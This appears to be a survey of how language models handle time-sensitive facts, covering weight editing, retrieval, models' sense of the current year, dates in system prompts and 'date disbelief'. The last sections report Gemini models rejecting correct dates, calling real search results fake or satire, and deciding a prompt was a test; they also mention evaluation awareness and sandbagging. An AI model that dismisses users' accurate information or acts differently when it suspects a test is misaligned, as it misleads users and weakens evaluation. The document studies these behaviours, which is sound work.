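Whichever editing method is used, a model can answer a direct question correctly without having fully adopted the new fact. GRACE's failures on reworded questions are an extreme case. In a harder test, the model would have to use the fact in a longer task, reason about whether it is true, or defend it against a user who insists that Tory is still mayor. A fact taught through synthetic documents should hold up better in such tests than one inserted by a small edit, because the documents present it in many settings and alongside its consequences. A change of mayor should also hold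 up better than a claim that contradicts much of what the model has learned.

### Which updates suit which method

ROME and MEMIT are best suited to correcting claims that were never true, where losing the old value does no harm. ROME is adequate for a single correction, while MEMIT is better for a large batch. AlphaEdit is a better choice when corrections arrive over time, up to a few thousand, as long as the developer checks the text the model writes as well as the probabilities. GRACE could work for an application where questions are always worded the same way.

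For a change of mayor, PRISM Edit is the only one of these editors designed both to preserve the old value and to set the answer to undated questions. Its scores on Llama 3 and Qwen3 are still too low for a developer to rely on it without checking each fact. Synthetic documents suit an important change with many consequences better, such as a new government, because the work of writing them and training on them is easier to justify. If the model already knows both mayors and only picks the wrong one when the question has no date, putting today's date in the prompt could be enough.

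## Supplying current facts by retrieval and search

When a user asks a question, a retrieval program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. New facts can therefore appear in answers soon after publication. For example, a model can name a mayor who took office after its training ended, although its weights still encode the previous mayor as the current one.

### From question to answer

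Suppose a user asks in August 2023, "Who became mayor of Toronto last month?" Retrieval then takes five steps:

1. The model, or the program around it, decides whether to search.
2. It writes a query, such as "Toronto mayor July 2023".
3. A search engine finds pages and ranks them. Lexical search looks for words that the query and the page share, and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns the query and each passage into vectors and compares their directions.
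4. The program puts the top results into the prompt, either as short extracts (snippets) or as full pages.
5. The model writes an answer based on the question and the results.

Errors involving time can occur at every step of retrieval. The model may fail to search when it needs to, or it may leave "last month" in the query. The search engine may rank a popular page about John Tory first. If the results name both Tory and Olivia Chow, the model has to work out which is current.

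*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), an early test of how much retrieval can help, asked models 500 questions. Some had answers that change within a year, others had answers that change more slowly or never, and some rested on a false premise. An answer counted as correct only if every statement in it was true. GPT-4 answered 28.6% correctly without search and 75.6% with ten dated Google results in the prompt, sorted from oldest to newest. On fast-changing facts, its score rose from 12.0% to 59.2%. Search also raised the score on facts that never change, from 64.3% to 94.4%, so fresh information was only part of the benefit. The number of results mattered more than their order. The score was 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen, while shuffling the results lowered the score by about two points.

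### Deciding whether to search

Current commercial models decide for themselves whether to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how well they do this, most recently in August 2026 with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 288 questions were about facts such as a company's current chief executive, and every answer had changed after the models' cutoffs. The prompts didn't tell the models to search. GPT-5-mini searched for 87.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93.9%, with the other two in between. When a model didn't search, it was wrong every time.

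The models answered only 61% to 71% of the questions correctly, including those they searched for. A simpler system that always searched Google and gave the same models a summary of the top two results scored 85% to 91%. Missed searches explain only part of that gap, and the two setups used different search engines. Kale examined the failed searches and found that most of the errors came from badly written queries or from outdated and weak sources.

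A model could better decide when to search if it knew how quickly an answer is likely to change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) asked six open models to sort questions by how soon their answers would change, using twelve classes from "within an hour" to "never". The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time, and the right class or a neighboring one 79% of the time. The reference labels were uncertain, since another language model produced them and people agreed with only 76% of a sample.

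For some questions, how quickly the answer changes depends on the situation. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and stays the same between them. When Piryani and colleagues described two situations for each such question, Gemma chose the right class for both only 14.8% of the time.

### Turning "last month" into a date

A search engine can't match "last month" to July 2023 unless something converts the phrase into a date. *MRAG* (2024) describes a system that extracts the time from a question and then ranks passages by time as well as meaning. In its tests, rewording the time in a question made a standard system worse at finding the relevant passages, especially at ranking them in the top five results.

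Documents can also omit parts of dates. A Japanese newspaper article published on October 21, 2025 may say only that something happened on "the 21st". Retrieval systems often split articles into short passages, and once a passage is separated from its publication date, readers can't tell which month the 21st was in. Yasuda and Ishihara (2026), in *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications*, wrote rules that restore the missing parts before the articles enter the search index.

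The rules calculate "last month" directly from the publication date. If a day number appears without a month and is later than the day of publication, the rules use the previous month, so "the 28th" in the October 21 article becomes September 28. But if the next words point to the future, as in "is scheduled to open", it becomes October 28. The rules correctly restored 248 of 256 expressions in the newspaper articles that Yasuda and Ishihara used to design them, and 427 of 463 in online news. They fail when an article starts referring to another year, for example by mentioning "October last year" and then just "November".

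The researchers then ran 133 questions that contained explicit dates. The table shows how often BM25, a standard lexical method, found the right passage, in percent:

| Text in the index | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 47.4 | 66.2 |
| Publication date added in front | 50.4 | 68.4 |
| Missing dates restored | 64.7 | 85.7 |

Adding the publication date helped much less, because a lexical method can't use it to work out what "the 21st" means. In embedding search, restoring dates put the right passage first more often for four of six models, but the passage appeared in the top three less often for three of the six. The test favors lexical search somewhat, since the questions contained the same full dates that the rules had put into the text.

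### Ranking by date

Once the question and the documents have dates, the search engine can take them into account. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, score each document by

α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ/τ).

Here Δ is the time between the document's date and the period in the question, or zero if the date falls inside that period. The constant τ sets how quickly the score falls as Δ grows, and α sets the weight of meaning relative to time.

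Suppose the question is who was mayor of Toronto in August 2023, with α = 0.5 and τ = 100 days. An article about Tory from August 1, 2021 has a similarity of 0.9, and one about Chow from July 12, 2023 has a similarity of 0.8. The Tory article is 730 days too early, so its time score is almost zero and its total is 0.45. The Chow article is 20 days too early, so its time score is 0.82 and its total is 0.81, which ranks it higher.

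This method's weakness is that it scores old documents lower even when they are still right. For a question about June 2025, when Chow was still mayor, the July 2023 article would score close to zero for its date.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested whether favoring newer documents keeps outdated facts out of search results. They compared monthly versions of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. A search engine that ignored dates returned a current document in its top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%.

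### Documents of different ages in one prompt

Since ranking can't remove every outdated document, the model often has to choose between old and new ones. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models the current date and the date on which each passage was last modified, and told them to prefer the latest information. Every prompt contained three passages, one of which had the current answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

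| Model | Other two irrelevant | One outdated, most relevant first | One outdated, newest first | One outdated, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 70.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 63.9 |

One outdated passage harmed answers far more than an irrelevant one. The Llama models did best when the newest passage came first, while Qwen did best when it came last. The test may be harder than real search in one respect, because the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article and looked almost identical to the current ones. Models tended to give confident wrong answers when a search returned only outdated passages, but more often said they didn't know when it returned nothing useful.

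Newer models cope better with outdated pages, but other kinds of page still mislead them. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Given only the documents that contained the answer, it scored 70.8%. Adding outdated pages lowered the score to 64.6%, and mixing in pages that answered a slightly different question lowered it to 55.6%. For example, a question about the record for Album of the Year awards came with a newer page about the record among performers. Someone else held the overall record, so a model that simply trusts the newest page will get this question wrong.

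Hu and colleagues then added false pages and old pages with new dates, and the score fell to 43.1%, or 34.0% when they also hid the web addresses. In another test, they swapped the dates of the outdated and correct pages without changing the text, which lowered the score by 7.3 points. The model evidently relied on the date label as well as the text, so a wrong date can mislead it in retrieval as it can in training.

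### Search-equipped models in 2026

With live web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the same 144 questions correctly, compared with 48.6% without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the search tool. When GPT-5.4 used DuckDuckGo instead of OpenAI's own search, its score fell to 36.1%, below its score without search.

Hu and colleagues traced the errors by rerunning each failed question with only the right documents, then with the other search results added back. Of GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9% involved an error in using the documents and 27.8% a failure to find them, with some involving both. This seems to contradict Kale, who mainly blamed queries and sources, but Kale used simpler questions, let the models search at most twice, and put each failure in only one category, counting an outdated source as a search failure.

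Models also make mistakes because they don't open the pages they find. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In one case, they gave the date as August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none, and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

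On direct questions, 93.5% of Luna's answers were correct, but it relied on snippets alone in 53.6% of its searches. The researchers then gave Luna and several open models identical search results. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Differences between the models probably explain some of this gap, since the weakest, Qwen3 8B, also opened the fewest pages.

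A more direct test used 50 claims about athletes. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening a page. When the prompt already included that page, it never accepted the outdated claim. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors to 8, so supplying the page did not always prevent errors.

A citation does not guarantee that the answer is current. In one set of questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer.

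### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A model usually follows a document when nothing else in the prompt bears on the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) defines this case as one where nothing in the prompt brings up the old answer. In its tests of this case, four of five models followed the document 97% to 100% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer and 94% to 99% when they were sure, so confidence made little difference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives confidence a larger role, concluding from earlier experiments that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on documents when their confidence is low.

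Models are also more likely to follow a document when it seems plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which models followed fluent but false passages 96% of the time. Passages made by crudely replacing one name with another were less convincing. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the less plausible a document is, the more likely a model is to answer from memory. That helps on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge but hurts on tasks that depend on the document. On the latter, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the document contradicted its memory in an implausible way than when the two agreed. This tendency could be a problem for surprising news, and in extreme cases models dismiss correct search results as fiction.

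Walters and colleagues examined the internal computations of three open models to see how they come to answer with the old value. Their prompts contained a football player's current Wikipedia page and a line naming his former club. They used the logit lens, a method that estimates which token a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. When Qwen3 8B gave the wrong answer, the new club scored higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club scored higher in the last few. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club scored higher throughout. In these failures, the page raised the new club's score but lowered the old club's score much less than it did when the model answered correctly.

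The prompt named the old club, so this test can't separate the effect of memory from that of the prompt. But users often name the old value too, as when they ask "Is Alex Chriss still the head of PayPal?" instead of "Who is the head of PayPal?"

### Retrieval and weight updates compared

Liu and colleagues compared retrieval with changes to the weights on facts that kept changing between January 2024 and October 2025. One example was the title of world's richest person, which changed hands six times. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ends in December 2023. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

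| Method | Facts before 2024 | One new fact | New facts from several dates | New facts about several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

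The weight editors failed almost completely. Fine-tuning taught the model many single facts, but the model could rarely combine them, for instance to list everyone who had been the richest person during 2024. Retrieval did much better on new facts, but it had the advantage of searching a database of the same facts the researchers had used to write the questions. The database included outdated values, but every value had a date, which many web pages lack.

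Plain retrieval also cut the score on facts from before 2024 from 46.0% to 10.8%. The database contained nothing that old, so each search returned facts from the wrong period, and the model often used them or failed to use what it had learned in training. Chronos, the researchers' own method, avoids this by prompting the model to recall relevant older facts and then arranging them with the retrieved ones on a dated timeline. When the researchers removed the recall step from the GPT-4o version, its score on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%, even though GPT-4o had learned many of those answers in training.

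Weight updates may not always cause so much forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) updated Qwen3 8B on changes between four monthly versions of Wikipedia. With most training methods, scores on changed and unchanged facts moved in opposite directions. The exception was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards the better ones. Its gains over the starting model were small, averaging 1.6 points and never exceeding 6.2.

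Current evidence favors retrieval for facts that change every few weeks, and correcting a document is also much easier than correcting a model's weights. For questions about the past, a system should check that the documents cover the right period before letting them override what the model learned in training.

### What a model never looks up

Retrieval only helps with facts the model searches for. Suppose a user asks for a program that sends customer emails to a language model, with an estimate of the monthly cost. The model writing the program has to choose which language model to call and which version of a software library to use, and it needs a price per token for the estimate. The user didn't ask about any of these, so the model may fill them in from memory. The program may then call a model that its developer has withdrawn, use functions that no longer exist, or cost twice the estimate.

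It is unclear how often models fail to check an outdated assumption inside a larger task, but Kale's results suggest that it is common. Kale's questions asked directly about the present, and the models still failed to search for 6% to 12% of them. Such an assumption is a much weaker cue to search than a direct question. The same problem arose when Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama about lead in workers' blood, and it answered with old safety thresholds and no warning that they might be out of date.

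A developer can put current prices and model names in the standing instructions, or tell the model to check the version of every library before writing code. Like weight editing, these instructions cover only the facts that someone has thought to list. They should include today's date, because a model that assumes the wrong year can put that year in its search query, and the results will seem to confirm it.

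## Which year a model takes as the present

A model with no date in its prompt still has to treat some year as the present when it writes a search query, works out someone's age or names the current mayor. Researchers can find out which year by asking the model or by checking which verb tense it uses. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University did both. The two results often agree, but they come from different stages of training, and changing one usually has little effect on the other.

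### Verb tense and direct questions

To test verb tense, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities for the next word. "Was" implies that 1960 is in the past. They repeated this for many years. The associative current year is the first year y for which

P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there").

They counted present and future forms together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model they tested this way, the five words together had more than 90% of the probability on average.

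The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. For base models, which have had only pretraining and often don't answer questions, they used unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is".

Across 13 base models, the associative current year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years. Five of the models show the range:

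| Model | Training cutoff | Lowest perplexity | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | early 2020 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

The comparison puts the perplexity method at a slight disadvantage because that method estimates the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, not the training cutoff. The 13 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since five were trained on versions of the Pile and three are Llama 3 models with the same cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but gave an estimate of January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, which is five years too late.

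Verb tense probably lags less than facts do because the prompt names a year. Old pages about other years aren't relevant, so the tense depends on whether most text about the named year treats it as past. Most text does if the year is long before the cutoff, but writers have had little time to look back on the last year or two, so the present and future tenses can still be more common. This would also explain why the errors were mostly in one direction, with eight of the 13 models switching tense before the year of their cutoff and only one switching after it.

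### Where each year comes from

The training data for OLMo 2 is public, so the researchers could compare the model's verb tenses with those in its training text. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, better selection. The researchers counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples from each stage. The verbs switched from past tense to present or future at 2020 in the first stage's text and at 2024 in the second's. In the model with 1 billion weights, the switch came at 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. In the model with 7 billion, it came at 2022 and then 2024. Training after these two stages hardly changed the years.

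The declarative current year was not as stable during pretraining. When pretraining ended, the smaller model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model assigned them a probability of only about 6%. After SFT, it answered 2023 every time, with a probability of 60%. 2023 was also the most frequent year in the SFT examples, while 2008 and 2010 were the most frequent in the two pretraining stages.

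SFT could have had this effect by teaching the model to answer the question, or by showing it examples that mention 2023. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the SFT of the smaller model with altered examples. First they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model still gave the same year each time, but that year was 2021, with a probability of 19%. A model they trained on the unaltered examples gave 2023 with a probability of 47.5%.

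Then they shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. In all eight versions, the declarative current year moved by the same amount, to within a year. So SFT taught the model to settle on one year, and the examples largely determined which. OLMo 2's year was already out of date when the Allen Institute for AI released the first OLMo 2 models in November 2024.

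### Two different computations

The researchers looked for a single number inside OLMo 2 7B that determines the tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied the number from one run into the other. They found a number at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22, that switched the tense to fit the year in the prompt it was copied from. Copying a randomly chosen number gave the expected tense 14% of the time, which is the share of prompt pairs where the tense should have stayed the same.

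Copying the number from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" also worked in the early layers, so at that point the model treats 1945 as a possible year even in arithmetic. The model seems to look up a tense for a year much as it looks up a mayor for a city.

The declarative prompts contain no year to look up. The researchers gave the model questions and unfinished sentences about the current year or today's date, and disabled attention or MLP outputs a few layers at a time. The parts of the model that mattered depended on the wording. The first token was often the most important, even when it had nothing to do with time.

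They conclude that models have no consistent mechanism for stating the current year, and that stating it doesn't depend on the mechanism for tense. The first conclusion is less certain than the result for tense, because the search may have missed a common mechanism. Some difference between the two tasks is also unavoidable, since the tense task goes from a year to a verb and the other has to produce a year.

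### Trying to change both at once

The researchers then tried to move both years to a chosen target in versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. They used three methods: a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) reading "The current year is [target year]", SFT on shifted years, and weight editing. They used ROME to edit the statement of the current year and MEMIT to edit the links between years and tenses. Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second:

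| Target | System prompt | Shifted SFT | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
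| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other year close to 2023. Applying both edits to the same model might have changed both years, but the researchers don't report trying this.

Shifted SFT moved the associative year forward by up to 27 years but hardly moved it back. This is probably because pretraining text contains very little about the 2030s, so a modest number of examples that treat those years as past can change the tense the model uses for them, whereas it contains much more about 2010, nearly all in the past tense, which is harder to override.

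The system prompt results come from a model whose SFT examples had all included the line "The current year is 2023". Over 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, this model stated the target year 94.6% of the time. A model without that training did so 50.7% of the time and was off by 6.8 years on average. So a model uses a date in the system prompt far more reliably if it saw one there during SFT. The associative year, however, matched the target only 1.7% of the time with that training and 1.4% without it.

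The 1.7%, or six target years out of 351, makes prompting look less effective than it would be in practice. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six must have been among the 12 targets in that range. The model therefore matched about half of the targets near its cutoff, which are the ones a user is likely to need.

The definition also counts only the first year at which the tense switches. The researchers therefore also used cross-entropy to measure how well the tenses of all the years fitted the target (lower is better). For the target 2223, the model without special training scored 0.30 when the system prompt gave the year, while a model with only its declarative year edited scored 0.73. The prompt apparently had some effect on tense that the associative current year does not capture.

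### Gemma and Qwen

The researchers repeated the system prompt test on nine newer models, without any further training. The table gives the percentage of the 351 target years that each matched exactly:

| Model | Declarative | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
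| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Neither column rises steadily with model size. The largest Gemma's low declarative score may come partly from the prompts, several of which ask for a story. A model that sets one story in another year changes its average and misses the target, even if it answers the plain questions correctly.

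The largest Qwen model matched the target on tense for 187 years, far too many to all be close to its cutoff. A prompt can therefore move the associative year a long way in some models, though not reliably in any model tested.

### What verb tense says about reasoning

Verb tense is a good way to estimate a base model's cutoff, but much weaker evidence of how a model reasons about the present. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year in the prompt with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". OLMo 2's training text ends more than two years before those Games, so a model with a general sense of the present should have favored "will" or "are". It favored the past tense for every event, including the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. The models seem to have learned which tense goes with a written year, but they don't seem to apply this to events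 whose year they have to work out.

The facts a base model gives can imply a different year from its tense. It can use the right tense for 2023 and still name a prizewinner from years before. On the study's 18 recurring facts, such as the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, the base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. After SFT, the models declined to answer 54% of prompts and gave the current answer for 25%.

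None of these experiments tested whether the associative year affects tasks such as calculating an age or choosing a year for a search. A model told that the year is 2041 may continue "In 2035 there" with "will" because its training text used "will" for that year, and still subtract dates correctly. Testing for an effect would require giving models such tasks while changing one of the two years and holding the other fixed.

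### Estimating the date without a clock

A model with no date in its prompt can estimate one from how developers release and retire models. Let C be the cutoff, D the delay until release and L the time the model then stays in use. The present must fall between C + D and C + D + L. If people use the model equally throughout, the average date on which someone asks it a question is

C + D + L/2.

The delay between a model's cutoff and its release varies a good deal. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than five months after its cutoff, while Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash almost sixteen months after its own (*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, 2026). Models also stay in use after release. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, eight Claude models retired between January and November 2026. Counting from the dates in their names, they had been available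 for 12 to 25 months, most of them for 12 to 14.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been through the whole cycle. Its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic. The date in its name is September 29, 2025, and it retired on November 30, 2026. D was therefore two months and L was fourteen, so the average date was

end of July 2025 + 2 months + 7 months = end of April 2026.

The model was available for 94 days in 2025 and 333 days in 2026. Without any other information, it should have given 2026 a probability of about 78%, even though its training text included nothing written that year. If it had always answered with its cutoff year, it would have been wrong almost four times out of five.

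A model can't know its own release and retirement dates during training, so it would have to use typical figures from earlier models. The estimate also needs some adjustment:

- Many people switch when a successor comes out, which makes earlier dates more likely.
- People can go on running a model with downloadable weights indefinitely, which makes later dates more likely.
- A model that judges its cutoff from what it knows will probably place it too early, as Grok-4 did, because people keep writing about any given month for years.

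A model should give clues in the prompt more weight than any of this. If a user had given Sonnet 4.5 a file saved on August 1, 2026, the present could only have been between that day and the end of November, and the best estimate would have moved to the end of September.

Developers could teach this reasoning during SFT, using example answers that give a best estimate of the year and how certain that estimate is. SFT on the shifted examples readily changed the year a model gave. Teaching a model to revise that year based on clues in the prompt might be harder, and the Stanford researchers didn't try it.

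### The date in system prompts

Developers now mostly avoid the problem by supplying the date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the system prompt for that model in the company's apps. The prompt gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of May 2026 and has a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date and time. It tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. For questions such as who holds an office, it tells Claude to give the latest answer it knows, mention that this may be out of date and suggest a web search.

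The prompt also includes a few facts from after the cutoff. One is that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on July 1. According to the prompt, Claude knows of this only from the notice, and there may have been later developments.

In the 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, published on Anthropic's *system prompts* page, the date is in the opening lines. In the later prompt for Fable 5.1, it is a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, attributes this placement to caching. A provider can reuse its processing of a prompt only up to the first change in the text, so putting the date near the end lets it reuse more.

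According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, these prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, not to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Those companies have to add the date themselves. The page also says that Anthropic publishes only one version of each current prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

OpenAI gives at least some models the current date when developers use them through the API. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, and it correctly answered August 15, 2025. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes the hidden text, which begins with a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and the current date.

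OpenAI had already begun adding a knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system messages. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the company explained that without it the model could not identify its knowledge cutoff and made more mistakes about events of the past year.

Giving a model the wrong cutoff can also do harm. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer reported that GPT-5.4 repeated the June 2024 cutoff from its hidden prompt and would not reliably answer questions about anything later. Another user got it to give news up to June 2025 without searching the web. If both reports are right, the prompt kept the model from using a year of its knowledge.

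People who run an open model on their own computers have to fill in these lines themselves. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models will not work correctly without a particular prompt format. Its example of that format includes a knowledge cutoff and gives the current date as June 28, 2025. Software that copies the example without updating it would give the model that same date every day.

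## Rejecting the correct date and suspecting a test

Putting today's date in the prompt only helps if the model accepts it. On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. Gemini 3 insisted that the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy then noticed he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 found his headlines were real and apologized.

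Gemini 3 had a reported training cutoff of January 2025, so its training data could not have included the headlines. Some caution about images it couldn't check was reasonable, since people do send models fake news. But a date after the cutoff was no reason for doubt, since people always use a model after its cutoff. Date disbelief means rejecting a correct date or treating recent events as fiction.

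### Real news as satire

Turning search on did not always solve the problem. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about current events. When asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But according to its reasoning, the search results, which were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as hypothetical.

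A third question was about the vice president hosting an episode of a talk show. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that the question was a test of how it handled information about the future. The prompt gave the correct date, February 12, 2026, which Gemini took as further evidence of a test.

The user found that Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable. The main drawback was the time and tokens the model used on an elaborate hypothetical before it gave an ordinary answer. A few examples from one user can't show how often this happens.

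Later models have the same problem. In a June 2026 post, Google DeepMind reported date disbelief in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader then ran a quick test on three open models and found it in Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, though not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B.

It is unclear whether Gemini 4, Google's current generation, still rejects the correct date and suspects a test. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, but a model can recognize tests without doubting the date.

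### How one model passes date disbelief to another

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment on where date disbelief comes from. The researchers wrote 800 prompts, each asking for a summary of a document dated 2026. A language model then checked whether each response, in its reasoning or its answer, expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The researchers measured date disbelief as the percentage of responses that did.

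Gemini 3 Flash showed date disbelief after SFT, while Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not. The two models differ in their pretraining, their SFT prompts and their SFT responses. To separate these causes, the researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data with four different sets of responses. One set was the original responses in Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

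Date disbelief depended on the responses used for training. Gemini 3 Flash showed it after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not after training on Olmo's. In the runs with a single teacher (the model that wrote the responses), the student's score was higher when the teacher's was higher, but always below it. Gemini's pretraining was therefore not enough to cause date disbelief, and Google's own SFT prompts were not necessary.

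The researchers then mixed responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Olmo. When they chose at random which prompts got which, date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Next they picked out the 734 prompts for which either model's response mentioned a date:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | present |
| Olmo | Gemini | absent |
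| none (prompts removed) | Gemini | present, almost unchanged |

Gemini's responses to about 7% of the prompts were enough to pass on the trait. Replacing them with Olmo's prevented it, but removing those prompts had almost no effect. The training data in the second row includes several hundred examples of a model handling dates normally, while the data in the third row includes almost none, so the student has to learn how to handle dates from Gemini's other responses.

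It is unclear what the student learns from those other responses. They may contain milder signs of doubt that the filter missed. Or the student may learn from them to behave like Gemini in general, including in how it treats dates. A third possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another model with the same starting weights. This is less likely because the teacher and student here had different starting weights.

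The experiment used only one student model and doesn't show how the teacher came to doubt dates. But it fits with Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which reports that reasoning models wrote the reasoning examples for that model's supervised fine-tuning. If those models doubted dates after their own cutoffs, Gemini 3 Pro could have learned to do the same.

### Where it could have started

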